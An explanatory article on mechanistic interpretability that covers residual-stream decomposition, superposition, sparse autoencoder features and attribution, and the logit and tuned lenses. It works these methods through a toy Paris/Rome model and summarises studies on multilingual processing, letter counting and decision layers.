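# The logit lens and sparse autoencoder attribution: how to read and trace a language model's intermediate predictions

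## From hidden states to predictions and features

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. After each layer, the model has a long list of numbers for each position in the text. The logit lens decodes these intermediate numbers into words. Sparse autoencoder attribution splits the same numbers into a few recognisable components, called features, and estimates how much each one contributed to the prediction. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations.

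Both also depend on one fact about transformers, which is that the vector behind the final prediction is a sum.

### How a transformer computes a prediction

The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, word pieces and punctuation marks from the model's fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry. Older models then add a second vector to mark the token's position. Most recent models instead encode position later, inside the attention computation, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. At each token position, the vector that enters the first layer is h_0, the starting value of the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The stream's value after layer ℓ is the hidden state h_ℓ.

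Each layer adds to this vector twice. First, an attention block carries information from one position to another. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at every position up to and including the current one, turns the match scores into weights, and adds a weighted sum of vectors from those positions to the current residual stream. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and their outputs add up. Then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the state by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons.

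Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out what follows when one unrolls the layers:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (output of attention block 1) + (output of MLP block 1) + … + (output of MLP block ℓ)

No block overwrites anything. If a late block is to remove something an early block wrote, it has to add the opposite vector.

To get a prediction, the model takes the final hidden state h_L at the last position and normalizes it. The common older recipe, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The normalized vector then meets the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row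 with the normalized state is that token's logit, its score:

z_t = W_U[t] · norm(h_L)

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_v exp(z_v). Adding the same constant to every logit therefore does not change the probabilities, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. For this reason, much of the work below tries to explain a logit difference rather than a single logit.

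The dot product of a row with a sum equals the sum of the dot products. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, use this to rewrite the logits as a sum of contributions from the token's embedding, every attention head and every MLP block. Normalization divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the split is exact only if that number is held at its value for the given input. Ferrando and colleagues do this, and fold the learned scales into the matrix that follows. Modern models also normalize the state before each attention and MLP block, so the same caveat applies there.

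### Neurons, directions and superposition

A sum over blocks is coarse, since a single MLP block may hold thousands of neurons. The natural next step is to interpret each neuron, which is difficult because many seem to stand for several things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

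The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are present at once, they interfere with one another only slightly, which the network can tolerate. Each neuron then helps encode many unrelated features.

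Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, not an established fact about large models, and Bricken and colleagues give a reason for caution. Suppose four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and a single on-off neuron must help predict it. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

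The dispute reopened in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to find the early evidence for superposition in image models and now thinks the field misread it. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that many neurons appear to mix several jobs because their original job expanded. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what one regards as a single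 thing. Some specialists were unimpressed. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' internal computation that researchers understand at below 0.01%.

Measurements followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, though they still found some polysemantic neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token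 to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is a lot to read for one token, even if each neuron is easy to interpret. Both experiments count how many neurons matter at once, which doesn't directly show that a neuron has one meaning.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to have two unrelated functions if judged only by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output for both topics. In the cases sampled,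 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The residual stream differs from the MLP neurons discussed so far. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the individual neuron a role of its own. As Barez and colleagues point out, nothing comparable singles out the coordinates of the residual stream, so a meaningful unit there may lie along any direction. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the need for compression is much greater in the residual stream. If so, one would still need a way to find the directions in a hidden state, even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

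### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers freeze the language model, run it on a large body of text, collect the hidden states from one layer, and train the SAE to reproduce them.

The encoder comes first. Feature *i* has an encoder direction e_i, and the SAE computes how well the hidden state h matches it:

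p_i = e_i · (h − b) + c_i

where b and c_i are learned offsets. A selection rule then turns the match p_i into the feature's activation a_i, which is zero for most features. The decoder adds up the survivors, each multiplied by its decoder direction d_i:

ĥ = b + Σ a_i d_i

The reconstruction error ε = h − ĥ is the part of the hidden state that the SAE does not reproduce. Including it makes the equation h = b + Σ a_i d_i + ε exact, so the SAE gives another way to write the hidden state as a sum. This sum is more useful when ε is small and the features are interpretable.

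Three selection rules are common.

| Rule | Activation a_i | What controls sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | p_i if positive, otherwise 0 | a penalty on the size of the activations |
| TopK | p_i if it is among the *k* largest, otherwise 0 | the number *k* |
| JumpReLU | p_i if it exceeds a learned threshold τ_i, otherwise 0 | the thresholds, learned under a sparsity penalty |

An SAE with ReLU is trained to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ a_i. The second term, the L1 penalty, pushes weak features to zero, but it also lowers the activations of features that are clearly present, an effect known as shrinkage. TopK avoids shrinkage by fixing the number of active features, and JumpReLU avoids it by letting a feature keep its full value once it exceeds its threshold. Researchers usually fix each decoder direction at length one. Otherwise an SAE could reduce the L1 penalty by making every activation tiny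 and every decoder direction long, without becoming sparser.

SAE dictionaries are typically 16 to 128 times the width of the model, according to Zhang and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Recovering so many activations from so few numbers is possible only because nearly all the activations are zero.

The SAE's training objective has no term for a feature's effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because that effect can then serve as an independent check on the feature's meaning. However, a feature can also be prominent in the hidden state and matter little to the prediction, or the reverse. The SAE doesn't name its features either. A person or another model chooses a label such as "France" after looking at the texts on which the feature is most active, and the label may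 be wrong.

### A toy model with two tokens

The model in this example is fictional and small enough to check by hand. Its residual stream has three coordinates, its vocabulary has two tokens, "Paris" and "Rome", and the model uses no normalization. The prompt might be "The capital of France is". The unembedding row for Paris is (1, 0, 0) and the row for Rome is (0, 1, 0), so the Paris logit is the first coordinate of the final state and the Rome logit is the second. The third coordinate does not directly affect either logit.

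At an intermediate layer an SAE finds two active features:

| Feature | Decoder direction | Activation | Contribution to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "France" | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | (0, 0, 2) |
| B, "a capital comes next" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

The contributions add up to the intermediate state, (0.6, 0.8, 2), so the reconstruction error is zero. The encoder directions equal the decoder directions and the offsets are zero, so the dot product of the state with each direction gives the activations 2 and 1. A stricter SAE would reconstruct the state less accurately. TopK with *k* = 1 would keep A and drop B, leaving a reconstruction error of (0.6, 0.8, 0). An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 would keep both features but shrink their optimal activations to 1.8 and 0.8.

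The last block adds 2 · max(0, third coordinate − 1) to the first coordinate. This is a crude stand-in for an MLP that retrieves the capital once the country is represented strongly enough. The third coordinate is 2, so the block adds 2. The final state is (2.6, 0.8, 2), and the logits are 2.6 for Paris and 0.8 for Rome. The difference of 1.8 gives Paris a probability of about 86%.

### Direct effects, indirect effects and interventions

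Feature A influences the prediction by a different route from feature B. A feature's direct effect is its influence on the logits through the residual stream alone, while the outputs of later layers stay fixed. Without normalization, its direct effect on token t is a_i (W_U[t] · d_i). For A this is zero on both tokens, because the unembedding rows have nothing in the third coordinate. A's indirect effect, its influence through later layers that read it, is the 2 that the last block adds to Paris. B is the other way round. It adds 0.6 to Paris and 0.8 to Rome directly, and the later block takes no account of it. (Some of the literature uses "indirect effect" differently, for how much of a lost prediction comes back when one restores a hidden state in a corrupted run.)

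To measure a feature's total effect, one can change the feature and run the rest of the model again. Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero or to its average over many texts. Setting it to zero is equivalent to subtracting a_i d_i from the hidden state, which leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. The choice between zero and the average hardly matters for a rarely active feature, whose average is close to zero, but it can change the result considerably for a feature that is active on most tokens. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state to change the output. The direction need not come from an SAE. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered models with the fixed vectors that single neurons write, which worked about as well as trained methods.

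In the toy model the interventions come out as follows.

| Intervention | State before the last block | Paris logit | Rome logit | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.8, 2) | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Ablate A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Ablate B | (0, 0, 2) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Steer by +1 along A | (0.6, 0.8, 3) | 4.6 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Steer by −1 along A | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

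Without A, the model predicts Rome, although A has no direct effect on either token. Without B, the lead of Paris grows slightly because B favours Rome a little. In the last row, halving A's activation hurts the prediction as much as removing A entirely, because the block already adds nothing when the third coordinate is 1. A feature's effect therefore need not be proportional to its activation, and the size of a change in activation can matter as much as the choice of feature.

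Zhang and colleagues call interventions of this kind the gold standard for locating the cause of a behaviour, but each feature tested requires another run of the model. This is manageable for two features, but a long prompt has active features at every position and every layer with an SAE. Researchers therefore often trace features to outputs with an estimate that takes less compute, then use ablation only on the features that look important.

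## The logit lens

The simplest way to read a hidden state from the middle of a model is to treat it as the final one. The logit lens normalizes h_ℓ with the model's own final normalization and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix:

lens_ℓ[t] = W_U[t] · norm(h_ℓ)

This is the formula for the model's real logits, with h_ℓ in place of h_L. The method needs no training, and one run of the model produces the hidden states for every layer and position.

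### Reading the scores

Each hidden state yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, so most people start with the top token. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on interpretability tools for non-experts, describes the standard display as a heatmap of layers against token positions. Each cell shows the top token and is coloured by that token's probability or rank, or by the entropy of the distribution (how spread out it is). Comparing cells shows where a token becomes more probable. For the prompt "Buenos Aires is the capital of", *VISIT* (2023) reports that the lens gives "Argentina" a probability below 1% before layer 8 of GPT-2 small and about 63% after it.

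The top token hides the runners-up, so it often helps to follow the rank of one chosen token, such as the model's eventual prediction. If that token climbs from rank 8,000 to rank 3, the reading has moved a long way towards the output, even though another token is still on top. To compare whole distributions, one can compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final probabilities p and the lens probabilities q:

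D(p‖q) = Σ_t p_t ln(p_t / q_t)

It is zero when the two agree, and it grows when the lens gives little probability to tokens that the model finally favours.

In the toy model, applying the lens to the state before the last block, (0.6, 0.8, 2), gives logits of 0.6 for Paris and 0.8 for Rome. Softmax converts these to 45% and 55%. The lens therefore predicts Rome, while the model's final output gives Paris 86%. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.36.

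The whole reading comes from feature B, "a capital comes next", since feature A, "France", has no direct effect on either token. Ablating A makes the model predict Rome but leaves the reading unchanged, while ablating B reduces both scores to zero without changing the model's answer. So the lens can miss the feature that decides the answer and show one that hardly affects it. *PatchLens* warns of both problems in real models, where later layers may overwrite a top token or rely on information that never appears as one. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, calls the ability to decode a value with the lens "representational rather than causal evidence" and therefore pairs its readings with interventions.

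### What the normalization changes

Leaving out the final normalization can change which token comes first. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes LayerNorm and RMSNorm as one formula:

norm(h) = g ⊙ Ph / σ(h) + b

Here P subtracts the mean from each coordinate, σ(h) is the scalar that divides the vector, g holds the learned scale for each coordinate, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and b is the learned offset. RMSNorm omits P and b. Folding P and g into the unembedding matrix gives each token t an effective row u_t = P(g ⊙ W_U[t]). The token's logit is u_t · h / σ(h) + W_U[t] · b.

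Under RMSNorm, dividing by σ(h) scales all the scores by the same factor, so it changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens. Without this step, if a hidden state doubled in length but kept its direction, its scores would double too, and softmax would usually give the top token a higher probability even though the ranking was the same. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so a lens without the division would tend to give the top token a higher probability in later layers just because the states are longer.

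The learned scales can change the order of the tokens. Suppose the toy model used RMSNorm. Dividing by the root mean square of (0.6, 0.8, 2), which is about 1.29, reduces the score for Paris to 0.46 and the score for Rome to 0.62, so Rome still scores higher. But if the learned scale for the first coordinate were 2, Paris would score 0.93 and rank above Rome. Mean subtraction and the offset can also reorder tokens because they change each token's score by a different amount.

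### The first readings, on GPT-2

The method dates from a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. The post studied the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 coordinates, as it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. (Those first plots normalized the states but left out the learned scale and offset. Later studies usually apply the whole final normalization, since the unembedding matrix learned to work on its output.)

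The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, then better guesses, which tended to approach the final distribution well before the last layer. In most cases, the eventual prediction was already among the top candidates by the middle layers. After "an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" at an intermediate layer and the correct "oregressive" later. After "model with 175", the lens first gave "million" and the model finally predicted a comma, though the abstract continues with "billion".

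GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so applying the lens to a token's embedding gives back roughly that token. Surprisingly, after a single layer, the reading looked more like the final output than the input. This led nostalgebraist to suggest that GPT-2 converts its inputs into predictions almost immediately and uses the remaining layers to refine them.

A commenter then pointed out that KL divergence isn't a distance. It depends on which distribution comes first, so a large divergence from the output doesn't measure how far the reading has moved from the input. New plots of the divergence from the input still showed a jump after the first layer, but a much smaller one. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, which is far better than chance.

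One prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma". At the position of that prediction, the word ranked low in the lens until the last few layers, but at the position of the first "plasma" it stayed prominent through the layers. So the information was in the model throughout, at the earlier position, and the model seems to have retrieved it late. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" faded even though they hadn't appeared earlier in the passage.

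### Why the projection works, and what it assumes

nostalgebraist offered two reasons why the unembedding matrix might produce sensible predictions from GPT-2's intermediate states, even though training didn't require this. First, each block adds to the residual stream, so anything the block doesn't change stays in the same coordinates. Second, training usually includes weight decay, which penalizes the squares of the weights and so favours many small changes over one large change. Two updates of size 1 have a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while a single update of size 2 has a penalty of 4. The state should therefore move gradually towards its final form.

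The final state is h_ℓ plus everything that later layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting those later updates to zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, describes this as equivalent to zero-ablating every later attention and MLP output. A lens reading is therefore the exact prediction of a truncated model in which the later blocks add nothing. In the toy model, the truncated version predicts Rome because it lacks the last block's contribution of 2 to Paris.

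This equivalence holds for models that normalize a copy of the state before each block, as most current ones do. Some older designs normalize the state itself after each addition, so later layers would change it even if their blocks added nothing. The chess network has this older design, so *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* sets the later blocks' outputs to zero but keeps the later normalizations.

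Even in a suitable model, the logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at layer 10 as at the end. nostalgebraist gave the counterexample of a model that rotates its hidden state at each layer before doing anything else. Such a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, but the lens would return gibberish. For a simpler example, suppose the toy model stored "France" in the first coordinate and the early Paris score in the third, and the last block swapped them back while doing its usual work. The intermediate state would be (2, 0.8, 0.6) and the final state would still be (2.6, 0.8, 2). The lens would then give 2 for Paris and 0.8 for Rome, which ranks the right city first, but only because it reads the strength of "France" as the Paris score.

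Measurements suggest that coordinates drift in real models. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B and found that it changes steadily with depth. It often changes sharply at the final layer, the one the unembedding matrix fits. A few coordinates with very large variance also appear at particular layers and can distort a reading.

The assumption is even weaker for vectors that never enter the residual stream. *VISIT* applied the lens inside GPT-2's attention blocks. Value vectors, which the attention block combines and adds to the stream, shared many top tokens with the block's output, but queries and keys, which are used only to compute match scores, shared almost none with the values they select. One explanation the paper offers is that queries and keys are in a different space, where the unembedding matrix has no meaning.

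### Where the lens fails

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little of use from the GPT-Neo models, and that running the model's last layer before decoding helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-2.7B part of the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next word. The same method can therefore pick up different kinds of information in different models.

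A reading can also look sensible but be biased. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the probability that the lens gives each vocabulary token over many texts, then comparing these averages with those for the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. An error of 4 bits on a single token means that the lens gives it one sixteenth of the probability it should have. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

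The bias arises because the later updates that the lens drops don't average to zero. Suppose the toy model's last block added 1 to the Paris logit on average over all prompts. The lens would then underestimate that logit by 1 on average. Belrose and colleagues argue that one therefore can't treat the sequence of readings as a belief that the model updates layer by layer, because the readings move in a predictable direction and a rational belief shouldn't. A token's logit may rise steadily through the layers just because the lens's bias is shrinking.

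Several newer lenses reduce such errors with a correction fitted for each layer. The problem persists in recent models. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes a test on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in which the strength of logit-lens readings stopped tracking what could be decoded from the hidden states, while a corrected lens still tracked it.

### English in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens to test whether multilingual models use English internally. They studied Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, so that the next token had to be Chinese. In two other tasks, the model repeated a Chinese word or filled a gap in a Chinese sentence. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that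 are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that they could read the probability of both versions from the lens at the last position.

On the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. When the task was to translate "fleur", for example, the middle layers decoded to "flower". In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the distribution is nearly uniform in layers 1–40, English dominates in layers 41–70, and Chinese takes over in layers 71–80. On the repetition task, though, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one.

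Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers represent concepts rather than words. They do not conclude that the model translates into English, works in English, and translates back, since most of the hidden state is invisible to the lens. They measured how strongly the state lines up with the unembedding rows, relative to how strongly those rows line up with one another. The figure stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30%. In their view, the concept of a flower lies closer to "flower" than to its Chinese equivalent because the model was trained on much more English, and the lens shows only the nearest tokens.

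They avoided fitted lenses on purpose. A lens trained to reproduce the final output would learn to turn an English-looking state into Chinese and so erase the effect under study. (The choice of text used to fit a lens can also change the language it reports.)

Seeing "flower" through the logit lens doesn't show that the model uses an English word to find the Chinese one. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, intervened on the model with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another and lets the second run continue. For each sentence, they took one translation direction in which the model did well and another in which it did badly, and copied the state at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a different sentence.

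In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patching in a state from a prompt that asked for English began to switch the output to English at layers 15–16. A state from the wrong sentence worked just as well, so the patch transferred the language but not the content. Patches began to transfer content at layer 17. On a reading comprehension task, patching in the state from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while patching in a state from a different question kept accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. When the patch came from a prompt that asked for a language other than English, the output language mostly switched at layers 22–24. These changes occurred in the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and logit-lens readings supported these layer locations.

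Qian and Scherrer interpret the first stage as a default towards English. Their evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, because the patched states came from prompts that asked for English. It shows where a state can make the model write English, but not that a translation into Chinese has to pass through an English stage. Unlike the 2024 readings, though, it is evidence about what the model uses.

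The switch was also hard to reproduce with SAE features. Qian and Scherrer chose three to seven language-related features per layer in Gemma, then removed those tied to the old language and added those tied to English. The output stayed in English only 0–5% of the time, the same as without intervention, whereas patching whole states produced English 76–97% of the time. The SAE reconstructed these states well, so a large reconstruction error can't easily explain the failure. A different dictionary or choice of features might still succeed.

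### Counting letters

Many language models are bad at counting the letters in a word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that these models often have the right count internally and then suppress it. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", with correct answers spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

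The evidence for early encoding comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a hidden state. At the last token of the word, probes recovered the letter count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words they hadn't seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

This shows that information about spelling is available, but it is less clear whether the model has worked out the answer. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so each probe's training determines which letter it counts. But the model has to combine the letter in the question with the spelling of the word, and it may fail at that step.

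To study late suppression, they used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that each model got wrong, tracking the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. This gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP added about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads 9, and the last MLP 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the increase came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points. The same pattern appeared in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and in versions trained to follow instructions.

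But a widening gap is weak evidence of suppression. The researchers looked only at wrong answers, so the gap had to be positive by the end. It can also widen while the correct answer gains probability. If the probability of the correct count rises from 1% to 20% and that of the wrong count rises from 1% to 50%, the gap grows from zero to 30 points although nothing has pushed the correct count down. Activation patching gave some support for suppression, as one attention head in Qwen's last layer consistently worked against the correct answer, but Datta and colleagues concede that patching isolates suppression less precisely.

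The lens could provide a better test. A reading taken just before the last layer is the prediction of a model without that layer. If the last layer overrides correct answers, the truncated model should count better than the full one. The comparison should cover all prompts, not only those the full model gets wrong.

### When the answer settles

Other studies look for the layer at which the model's choice becomes visible. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, Kongmanee (2025) gave GPT-2 questions along with several documents, one of which contained the answer. For each question, Kongmanee recorded the layer at which the correct token first ranked first and the layer after which it stayed there. The gap between these layers was largest, on average, when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. Kongmanee takes this as a sign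 that predictions for such prompts need more refinement. The results are preliminary and cover one small 12-layer model.

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. They used the lens to rank the four answer letters at each layer. They called the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improved most the hard decision layer. The results for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, were as follows.

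| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

The definition always picks out some layer, so the existence of a hard decision layer means little by itself. The size and position of the jump are more interesting. In Qwen3-4B the change is abrupt and occurs at layer 25 on all four datasets. Neither further training on similar questions nor offering three or five options moved it. The pattern is less clear in the other models. Llama's layer moves from 18 to 23 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and Mistral's readings are already well above chance before the supposed decision.

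The jump also has two possible explanations. Layer 25 may compute the answer, or earlier layers may compute it in directions that the unembedding matrix can't decode, and layer 25 may then convert it into a letter. On QASC, a science dataset, when the options were labeled i, ii, iii and iv instead of A to D, Qwen's accuracy was only 57% after layer 25 but reached 77% by the end, so the visible decision depends partly on the answer labels. The study reports only readings, which can't separate the two explanations.

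Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that one could delete the layers after the decision without losing performance on multiple-choice tasks. Their results support this for Qwen with ordinary labels but not for the others. Since a lens reading is the prediction of a truncated model, the table gives a rough estimate of the loss from deletion, which for Llama is 17 percentage points on CommonsenseQA.

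In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested a lens reading with an intervention. They decoded Pythia-6.9B's hidden states with a fitted lens and found that the model first gathers the valid options at the top of the ranking, usually in the first half of its layers, and chooses among them later. They then copied the hidden state at the answer position from a sentiment task, where the options are "positive" and "negative", into a run on questions with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a layer after the transition. This change occurred at the layer the lens had indicated, so the reading correctly predicted the effect of the intervention. However, the test only covers which set of options the model uses, not which option it picks.

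The same study found that early readings consist mostly of very common words. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions, and almost 80% of those early top tokens later changed. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts from statistical guesses. But a fitted lens should also predict common words when a state contains little information about the next token, because doing so minimizes its error. They report further tests of the lens to rule out this explanation.

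### What the scores reveal about the input

The studies so far look for the next token, but Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked how much other information the logits contain. They showed images of simple objects to three vision-language models and asked questions with one-word answers, such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" They then trained probes to recover other facts about the image from the hidden states, the final logits, and the trajectory of a few tokens' logits through the layers. To compute the trajectories, they used a fitted lens, not the plain logit lens.

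The table below shows the probes' results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Colour and shape refer to the object in the question, and the last column gives the average error in the number of other objects.

| What the probe receives | Colour | Shape | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 85% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Trajectory of two tokens | 62% | 93% | 1.13 |
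| Equally many top final logits | 85% | 98% | 1.27 |
| Two final logits ("Yes" and "No") | 14% | 37% | 1.78 |

Probes recover little beyond the answer from the final logits of two tokens, but a good deal more from the logits of the same two tokens across the layers. When given an equal number of values taken only from the final logits, probes do as well or better on the object the question asks about, and slightly worse on the rest of the scene. Some of the recovered facts were already in the question, but others, such as the object's size, were not.

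Many commercial models let users see the 20 highest logits. When Fedzechkina and colleagues restricted the probes to those logits, accuracy fell, but the probes still recovered many facts at rates above chance, in some cases from as few as 100 queries. A user could therefore learn things about an input that the model's owner assumed were hidden.

These results don't mean that the model uses the object's size to answer a question about its colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues state that probes measure what information is available, not what the model uses. The final logits show this difference clearly, because no later layer uses them and much of the extra information is in the scores of tokens other than "Yes" and "No", which the model is very unlikely to choose.

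## The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens leaves out what later layers would add to a hidden state. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens add an estimate of that missing part before decoding. Each uses one fixed matrix per layer for all prompts, so a reading takes little compute. The tuned lens learns its matrices by matching the model's final output, while the Jacobian lens computes them from the model's derivatives. As a result, the tuned lens tends to show the model's answer, and the Jacobian lens more often shows the steps towards it.

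### Training a lens to match the output

The simplest repair to the logit lens is a constant. If the toy model's last block adds 1 to the Paris logit on average, adding 1 to every Paris reading removes the bias, and the state (0.6, 0.8, 2) now gives 1.6 for Paris and 0.8 for Rome. But a prompt about Italy gets the same extra 1 for Paris. Belrose and colleagues therefore combine the constant b_ℓ with a matrix A_ℓ, which can also move information from the coordinates that layer ℓ uses to those that the unembedding matrix expects:

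tuned_ℓ(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The tuned lens is trained by freezing the model and adjusting A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. A_ℓ starts as the identity matrix, so training starts close to the logit lens. The target is the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so the loss doesn't push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

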